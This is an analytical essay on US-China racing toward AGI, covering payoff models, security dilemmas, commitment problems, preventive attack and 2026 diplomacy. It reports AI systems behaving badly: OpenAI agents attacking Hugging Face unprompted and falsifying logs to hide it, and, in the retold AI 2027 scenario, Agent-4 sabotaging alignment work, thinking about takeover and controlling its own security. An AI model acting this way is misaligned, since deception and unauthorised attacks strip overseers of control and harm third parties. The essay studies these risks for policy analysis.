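Many advocates of racing accept that AGI is dangerous but think that losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons, and that the free world's survival would be at stake. A dictatorship with that advantage could end free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent, leaving a democracy that had held back out of caution no chance to correct its mistake.

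Institutions have backed this view. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (January 2025), a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, also took the Manhattan Project as a model.

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they illustrate the case for it with a numerical example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. Building then halves the risk, so a government that cares above all about its own survival will build.

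Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list three further arguments that others make for racing to AGI. First, AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would postpone those benefits. Second, safety researchers learn most from advanced models, both by studying them and by using them as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research. Third, if AI soon speeds up its own development, AGI is near and the first country to reach it could pull far ahead.

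Amodei has moved away from part of this case during 2026. In a January essay, he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Semafor summarised his advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September, two developments had persuaded him to call for the slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

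He also thinks that time has become more valuable. In 2023, he argues, researchers could have done little with a pause, because the models were too weak for them to learn much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can now learn so much from existing models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This weakens the claim that slowing AI also slows safety research.

But Amodei still accepts the premise behind racing, writing that declining to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Among American companies, though, he treats the race as a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if the others did. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both backed him. Their support suggests that he may be right about the companies. But Musk expected companies to hold back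 new products and continue research at the same speed, which would not slow a race that takes place inside the companies.

Xi Jinping was less receptive and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. A plan in which both countries slow down but one keeps its lead differs from the outcome in the first table where both are careful, because there they do equally well.

### The four assumptions behind racing

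*Against racing to AGI* breaks the case down into four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Someone else is racing or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four and argue that racing is still a bad idea. They list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AI takes over, someone misuses obedient AI, a state starts a war to stop a rival, a series of disruptions causes society to collapse, or people gradually hand power to AI until they can't take it back. Technical alignment work addresses only the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however fast the AI improves.

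They also answer the argument that safety research needs advanced models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next. And a test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping.

Of the four assumptions, they later question the second and the fourth. Acting on the fourth can make it true, because a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race. The calculation with the 10% and 20% risks leaves this out by treating China's 20% as fixed. If American restraint, backed by an agreement, brought the Chinese risk below 10%, the same calculation would favour holding back. The calculation also leaves out the chance that China would attack an American project to stop it. The evidence on whether China is already racing is mixed.

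Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by changing the first payoff table. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They raise the value of mutual care from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, perhaps helped by deterrence. The result is a stag hunt in which a country should be careful if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will be careful too.

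The argument depends mostly on its third step. After the first two, they write, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than being careful, and it does better if the rival races. A country would have to be completely certain that its rival would be careful before it chose to be careful itself. Someone who accepts everything they say about the dangers of racing, but expects little from an agreement with Beijing, could therefore still conclude that the United States should race. The dispute is largely about what cooperation could achieve.

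### Would winning be decisive?

The case for racing depends most on the second assumption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". In the RAND model, such an advantage would make the gap between *A* and *B* enormous.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could give a country this kind of military dominance only under two conditions. The jump in capability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or step in to stop it. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since the United States could not dominate a country that can still destroy American cities.

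Both conditions make the race more dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack first, and an AI that improves suddenly is harder to control. The winner's own citizens would also be at risk, because the few people in charge of such an AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Axios notes that even Amodei names AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. So if the prize is as large as advocates of racing believe, the shared danger is probably large as well. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, which makes it too easy to imagine a huge prize with only modest danger.

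The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Theft, imitation and sabotage would help the trailing country stay close. AI that rapidly improves itself could open a gap of fifteen levels, but it would also make it more likely that no government controlled the leading AI.

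According to CNAS, even a country with a clear lead would have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence. AGI would need to do specific, valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that might be unworkable. A better drone design, for example, would not help win battles until factories had produced the drones in large numbers. CNAS identifies five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, control over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political upheaval. The last two could easily hurt the country that developed AGI first.

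This is a good objection to the idea that a country wins on the day it builds AGI, but a weaker one to the idea that an early lead could become permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. In some simulations, the follower copies the leader and the gap closes. In others, wider use of AI gives the leader more data and more money to invest, and a modest lead grows into lasting dominance without any self-improving AI.

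A lead that grows in this way gives the follower time to respond, and Sytsma finds that responding early works much better than responding late. The model also favors the leader, because it assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly, works reliably and never escapes control. Together with CNAS's argument, the model suggests that being first matters a great deal if the leader can also put AI to use quickly across its economy and armed forces, but much less otherwise.

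A country could also try to make second place less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win or slow the race. Payoff tables with only two choices leave this option out. In the RAND model, it would raise *B* and so reduce the gain from racing. It might also reduce the shared cost, which would make racing more attractive, so the overall effect could be to speed up the race or to slow it.

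The race can stop being a prisoner's dilemma if governments doubt that victory would be decisive. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, halving the gap between first and second place from 60 to 30 cuts the gain from accelerating from 18 to 9, which turns the game into a stag hunt. But both governments have to believe that winning matters less, and President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he doesn't. Even if both did, with these payoffs each would hold back only if it was at least 90% sure that the other would too.

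## How trust breaks down

A government that will slow down only if it is 90% sure its rival will do the same must trust that rival a great deal. It also has to trust an AI company on its own side to report what the newest models can do, and the company has to trust those models to work as instructed. In *AI 2027*, trust fails between Washington and Beijing, between the White House and OpenBrain, and between OpenBrain's staff and their AI, and each failure makes the others worse.

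### Why defence can look like attack

Two states can end up in a race that neither wants because of a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the best-known account of it in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Tanks, unlike a border fortress, can move into another country, so they alarm the neighbours even if the state that buys them only wants to defend itself.

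Outsiders usually can't tell whether an AI is being used for peaceful or hostile purposes. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is designing medicines or planning cyberattacks. A company can also keep its best model secret, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in AI 2027.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspections may fail in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but to check a leading AI model they would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses, which could expose military weaknesses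 and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where a state must either leave its rival suspicious or reveal information too sensitive to share.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can make military technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to create such differences on purpose, for example by using separate hardware for military AI. That could help with drones and ships. It would help much less in the race in *AI 2027*, where the worrying activity is research inside a data centre that could lead to a weapon or a better chatbot.

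Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI breakthroughs to be fairly public, because companies have products to sell, and they expect any lead to be too short and uncertain to exploit. Both expectations become doubtful once AI speeds up its own development. A company may then gain more from using a model for research than from selling it. Anthropic's staff were already working with an unreleased model in the autumn of 2026.

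Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, considers the murky period before AGI the most dangerous because governments may misjudge their rivals' capabilities. She suggests that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race staying open, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain becomes more secretive as it speeds up.

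### Promises that a rising power can't make

Even if Beijing were certain that Washington had no plans to attack, it would have to worry about what a much stronger United States might do later. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength. James Fearon, another political scientist, showed in 1995 how this can lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off. War is costly, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. But the deal fails if the weaker side doesn't believe that the stronger one will still keep it in a few years.

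Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for the next ten years. A war would cost each of them 100 and give the winner all of it from then on. If each has a 50% chance of winning today, war is worth 400 to each (half of 1,000, minus the cost) and an even split is worth 500, so they should split it.

Now suppose one state knows that its chance of winning will drop to 20% in a year. War will then be worth only 80 to it (20% of 900, minus 100), so its rival can make it accept 80 for the remaining nine years. Even if the rival gives it the whole 100 in the first year, waiting brings it only 180, while fighting now is worth 400. The rival would promise an even split to avoid the war, but would have no reason to honour the promise a year later.

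If the same decline takes six years, at five percentage points a year, the war is avoidable. After the first year, fighting is still worth 305 to the declining state, so its rival can make up the difference by conceding 95 that year. Smaller concessions are enough in later years. When the whole decline happens in a single year, no concession that year is large enough to make up for it.

AI that speeds up AI research could produce this kind of sudden shift. In *AI 2027*, China seeks an arms control treaty in August 2027, when the United States is pulling ahead, and American officials would rather extend their lead than bargain it away. An American president who sincerely promised restraint couldn't bind the next one. Amodei's proposal to slow down while preserving the American lead has the same weakness for China, which would have to trust the United States with whatever advantage that lead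 eventually brought.

Fearon has since given a reason to doubt that AGI would shift power much. In his paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI won't cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet Washington can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

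To change this, AGI would have to let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike, which nobody could rehearse, or stop every bomb, including any the rival had smuggled in. Fearon considers both unlikely. If he is right, an AI lead wouldn't cut China's chance of defending its most vital interests from 50% to 20%. The lead could still matter in a fight over something less vital, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

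His argument calms a crisis only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do. He advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power when its rival is nervous. But the US government has much less influence over such beliefs than the AI companies, which can attract investment by making bold claims. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials are unsure whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, so they plan for the possibility.

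### The theft of Agent-2

In February 2027 OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn him that this would stop the company from producing valuable technology, so he only adds security requirements to its defence contract.

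They come too late to prevent the theft. China's leaders order their spies and hackers to steal the model's weights, probably with the help of an OpenBrain employee, perhaps an unwitting one. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer. The company tells the White House, which sees unmistakable signs of a state operation and retaliates with cyberattacks.

The theft damages more than relations between the two governments. It shows the White House that a private company can't protect a strategic asset, so military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team. Partly out of fear of Chinese infiltration, OpenBrain later puts Agent-4, its best hacker, in charge of the company's cybersecurity, and so relies on an AI it can't check.

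Beijing could regard the theft as defensive, because American export controls have left it short of chips and it believes that falling further behind would make it vulnerable. Washington sees an aggressive rival and tightens the controls further in August, which gives China more reason to fear being left behind.

### Real disputes over copying

The main copying disputes of 2025 and 2026 are about distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after DeepSeek released a surprisingly powerful and efficient model, according to The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* In September 2026, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made a much broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*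 alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu have collected answers from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Distillation gives a company much less than the theft in *AI 2027* gives China. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the copier needs only a model's answers, not its weights. But the copier still has to train its own model, which may lack some of the original's abilities, and it needs access to the original. Anthropic reported that the seven Chinese labs it had caught since February had targeted its generally available models. Distillation would have been little use against Agent-2, which OpenBrain never released. The American agencies also accuse Beijing only of probably knowing about the copying, whereas in the story China's leaders order the theft.

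People also disagree about how much the copying achieved. Charles O'Neill of Baseten told the *New York Times* that people exaggerate how much Chinese AI owes to Anthropic's models, though his company sells access to Chinese technology. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, is more persuasive because his company has complained of distillation. According to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, he is among those who say that distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. Some legal specialists think that distilling a closed model probably isn't theft, although using fake accounts to do it breaks the companies' rules.

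Because the facts and the law are both open to dispute, each government can keep to its own version. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop "smearing China". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions in July. Beijing promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The real dispute has built up over two years, and the two governments still disagree about what happened, whereas in *AI 2027* a single dramatic theft raises tensions.

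### Governments and the companies they depend on

In the story, the White House tightens control over OpenBrain's staff in the months after the theft. From May, everyone working on the company's models has two months to get a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles. So do employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. The screening misses one spy, who isn't a Chinese national, and removes some of the people most likely to warn about a dangerous AI.

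American allies know even less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the company counts only external release as deployment. It uses Agent-3 internally, so it tells the British government nothing about the model. In August the White House finally gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3, hoping for their support in a conflict with China.

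By then the president has begun to worry about the AIs. People have flattered him and later betrayed him, and he wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. The government is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees but still has to take the company's word for much of this. The government also has a plan to seize other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens to catch up, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Fear of China could lead the White House to give far more power to a company it doesn't trust.

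Fear of a rival can weaken oversight long before AGI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules because they think the rules will make them lose the race. This makes sense only if the rules slow companies down a lot, the extra speed produces a lasting lead, and the lead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. His evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because test scores are a poor guide to how long a lead will last. He also argues that a country can win the race and still be less safe if it ends up with AI it can't control, and this objection doesn't depend on the performance figures.

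In 2026 the American government sometimes held its companies back, as when it restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June. Another dispute, over encryption, began in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

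The NSA also wanted a small team working closely with the agency to do any further research, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. It is unclear whether every company agreed to pause. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

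This is partly the reverse of *AI 2027*, where the government mostly wants its leading company to go faster. Here the companies brought the problem to the government, which asked them to stop. But the talks stayed secret for months, and VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The LessWrong user interstice (2026), who reposted the article, highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Outsiders can't judge whether such decisions were sensible, and a company that gives up a line of research can't easily tell whether its competitors have done the same. A scenario in which officials always push for speed would leave out this kind of conflict.

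### The memo about Agent-4

In September 2027 Agent-3, which is responsible for testing Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, meaning research on how to make AI follow its developers' intentions. Noise should make an AI worse, so one explanation is that Agent-4 has been subtly sabotaging this work and the noise disrupts the sabotage. Tools that read an AI's internal activity also show that copies of Agent-4 think about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often, sometimes during unrelated tasks.

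OpenBrain's safety researchers argue in an internal memo that the company should stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. They have also shown, using AIs they deliberately made misaligned, that the company's training wouldn't reliably remove or reveal misalignment, though this doesn't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. Their opponents reply that the tests often give false alarms, and that Agent-4 can't do much harm inside a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching it. But Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and runs the data centre's security, which weakens this reply.

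An example with invented numbers shows why such evidence may not be enough to stop a race. Suppose that, before the tests, the researchers saw a 20% chance that Agent-4 was misaligned, and that such warning signs would appear in 90% of misaligned AIs and 40% of harmless ones. Out of 100 AIs, 18 of the 20 misaligned ones would show the signs, and so would 32 of the 80 harmless ones. An AI that shows them therefore has an 18 in 50, or 36%, chance of being misaligned.

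A 36% chance of disaster would be an overwhelming reason to stop if there were no rival, but DeepCent is two months behind. Suppose the people in charge consider an AI takeover and defeat by China equally bad. They expect Agent-4 to take over if it is misaligned and they keep using it, and they think a pause would prevent this but carry a 50% chance of losing to China. They would then keep using Agent-4, because the 36% risk is smaller than the 50% risk. If DeepCent were far enough behind to cut the risk of losing to 10%, they would pause on the same evidence.

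A second, independent warning of the same strength would raise the chance of misalignment from 36% to 56%, enough to justify a pause even with DeepCent so close behind. But more tests take time, and OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The rivalry makes a pause riskier and leaves less time to find out whether one is necessary.

The officials may also overestimate how much the United States would lose by pausing. They treat a Chinese victory as a victory for China's leaders, but DeepCent has built on a stolen American model and may control its AI no better than OpenBrain controls its own.

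In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public learns on the same day that Agent-4 exists and that it may be dangerous. Congress issues subpoenas. Foreign allies discover that the Americans have been showing them obsolete models. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have been stirring up the American backlash, so officials in Washington could easily dismiss the demand as a trick to help DeepCent catch up.

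The White House has also started to fear OpenBrain's power. It considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off after employees protest, and sets up the Oversight Committee instead. It tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight, although the committee still gets most of its information from the company.

As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. But when OpenBrain trained Agent-3 to be honest earlier, researchers caught it lying less often and couldn't tell whether it had become more honest or better at lying. More training might likewise remove the warning signs from Agent-4 without changing its goals.

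### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Actual relations between Washington and Beijing on AI were mixed in 2026. Washington made its September accusation over distillation about two weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, and it had made a similar one in April, before Trump went to Beijing. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), Xi's visit still produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

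American and Chinese accounts described the dialogue differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, referred only to artificial intelligence.

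Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, Xi called on both countries to keep AI "under human control", which is much vaguer. Without a written agreement, the two governments could easily disagree later about what they had promised. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, because commanders under pressure may otherwise come to rely on a machine's advice.

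The incident channel is more practical. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message could stop the victim from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack, and it would reveal much less than an inspection.

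The channel wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because neither side would learn from it what the other will do with a large lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Washington also intends to keep restricting sales of advanced chips, and Beijing is unlikely to see the restrictions as purely defensive.

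Triolo adds that before the channel can work, each government needs a system requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments need to agree on what counts as serious. The companies also have to know what their AI has done. The nearly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal the attack by falsifying the logs.

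## Sabotage, preventive attack and deterrence

A state that can't rely on its rival's promises may try to stop the rival's AI project by force. In a *preventive attack*, it strikes to keep the rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival isn't about to attack. Its leaders can usually wait, unless they come to think that in another month it will be too late.

### From spying to plans for an attack

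In *AI 2027*, the United States and China go from spying to planning attacks on data centres in six months.

Spying is the easiest step because governments do it anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence services need little reason to watch a rival's AI, and that military hackers prepare attacks on foreign technology even when the stakes are low. The main restraint is that a spy who gets caught loses access, which is partly why China's leaders in the story wait for a model worth stealing. Spying can also alarm a rival more than the spies intend. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing the secrets behind it.

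A state with access to a rival's systems could also quietly corrupt a training run, so that months of work produce a disappointing model. The victim might blame its own engineers, which makes retaliation less likely. But a government that doesn't know about an attack has no reason to change course, so secret sabotage can delay a rival without deterring it. Sabotage also risks the loss of access that spies want to keep.

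An open cyberattack suits a president who wants to punish a theft without killing anyone. In the story, the American attacks after the theft of Agent-2 do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Washington ends up worse off, because Beijing knows it is under attack, DeepCent still has Agent-2, and the remaining ways to stop DeepCent are more violent.

Both countries then move forces around Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. This shows resolve without committing either side to fight, but the island was already a source of tension. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes growing concern in Washington that China might use force or coercion to annex it. AI gives Beijing another motive, because China can't buy enough advanced chips to catch up, but a blockade or an invasion could stop the United States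 from getting new ones. In August 2027 Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan.

Cutting off Taiwan's chip supply would help China much more in a slow race than in a fast one. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and in AI 2027 they own 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenBrain's speed-up comes mostly from better algorithms, which it could keep developing for months without new chips. China would lose chips too, since many of those it smuggles or rents are made in Taiwan, and it would risk war with the United States. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional war, because better targeting hurts whoever has to cross open ground. But he adds that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that the defender needs time to adapt.

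In the same month, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Armed forces draft many plans that nobody carries out, so the request is a smaller step than it sounds. It is still odd, because the US is ahead and a preventive attack normally appeals to the side that is losing ground. In *AI 2027*, however, each side could believe that it is losing ground and has to act soon. Washington sees its lead shrinking to two months, while Beijing faces a gap worth nearly three years of research at human pace.

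### How a shift in power could lead to war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a country that races could lose to its rival, set off a war or lose control of the AI. Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the paper isn't an independent second opinion.

Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to war in several ways. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some governments might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans should make that decision, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to that limit. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

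AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could disagree about which of them was stronger, and both could go to war expecting to win. Either might enter a confrontation without knowing that enemy hackers were already inside its systems. Fearon thinks the same uncertainty could have a mild calming effect, because commanders who suspect an enemy has got into their networks will be less confident about starting a complicated operation. This works only if both sides have the problem. A country that could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's systems would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

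States have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The main argument is that AI that rapidly improves itself could produce the same fear very quickly. This would be a sudden form of the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power against its rival.

Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not destroy the programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if the rival's AI were clearly already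 improving itself rapidly.

The first of these doubts has weakened. By September 2026 Washington was calling its talks with Beijing the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", so the people who would give the orders had at least heard of the idea. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously won't prepare for losing control of it either.

A simple calculation shows how much the decision depends on leaders' beliefs. Let *L* be the loss if the rival gains dominance, *p* the chance that this will happen unless someone stops it, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, and *C* the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if

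*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 30 and an attack has a 50% chance of working. The state should then attack if it thinks *p* is above 60%. If the attack had only a 25% chance of working, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if *p* were 100%. A 5% risk that the attack leads to a nuclear war, with a loss of 2,000, would raise *C* to 130, and no attack would be worthwhile. But leaders who thought that domination by the rival would be as bad as nuclear war would set *L* at 2,000 too, and with a 50% chance of success they would attack if *p* was above 13%. Exaggerated claims about what AGI will do for the winner could therefore be dangerous, because they could make an attack seem worthwhile.

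Fearon considers a planned first strike against a nuclear power unlikely, even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A modest improvement in first-strike weapons could also lead a rival to take countermeasures that create new risks, such as hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed.

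### Smaller wars that draw in the great powers

Other countries' wars could also draw the United States and China into fighting each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines whether smaller conflicts are nearly as important a source of catastrophic risk as direct confrontation (within a factor of ten).

Their first model multiplies four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm things down fail. They label the result the probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict, but because it includes the number of conflicts, it is closer to an expected rate of such wars. In an invented example with 60 conflicts a year, opposing great powers join 5% of them and 20% of those create serious pressure to escalate,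 which gives 0.6 dangerous cases a year. If diplomacy fails in 5% of these cases, there are 0.03 great-power wars a year. If it fails in 10%, there are 0.06.

AI could do the most harm by affecting that last quantity. No proxy war led to a direct war between great powers during the Cold War, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was constant and was managed successfully, sometimes only barely. Leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide, recognised each other's nuclear red lines, and could deny responsibility for what their allies did. Autonomous weapons, faster decisions and convincing fakes could weaken these protections. Kempkey and colleagues list the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan as high-risk cases, and note that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time.

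In a second model, many small wars gradually worsen relations between the great powers, which makes any crisis more likely to escalate. Wars also let armies test AI weapons, and the results can speed up military competition elsewhere.

Kempkey and colleagues find it "somewhat likely" that proxy wars and alliances will increase the risk of great-power war, and likely that smaller wars will destabilise relations and speed up military AI competition. These ratings express confidence that a risk will rise, but don't indicate by how much. They don't estimate the risk of direct confrontation, so they can't show whether the risk from smaller wars comes within a factor of ten of it. They also treat each route separately, which would understate the total risk if the routes reinforce one another and might count the same danger twice if they share a cause. The whole argument depends on weaker states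 and armed groups getting capable AI, and they don't try to estimate when that will happen.

The paper is more useful as a list of what race scenarios leave out than as a measurement. In *AI 2027*, India, Israel and Russia demand a pause after the leak, but the military crisis remains almost entirely between the United States and China.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If governments are likely to attack threatening AI projects anyway, they might be able to use the threat of attack as a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this under the name *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

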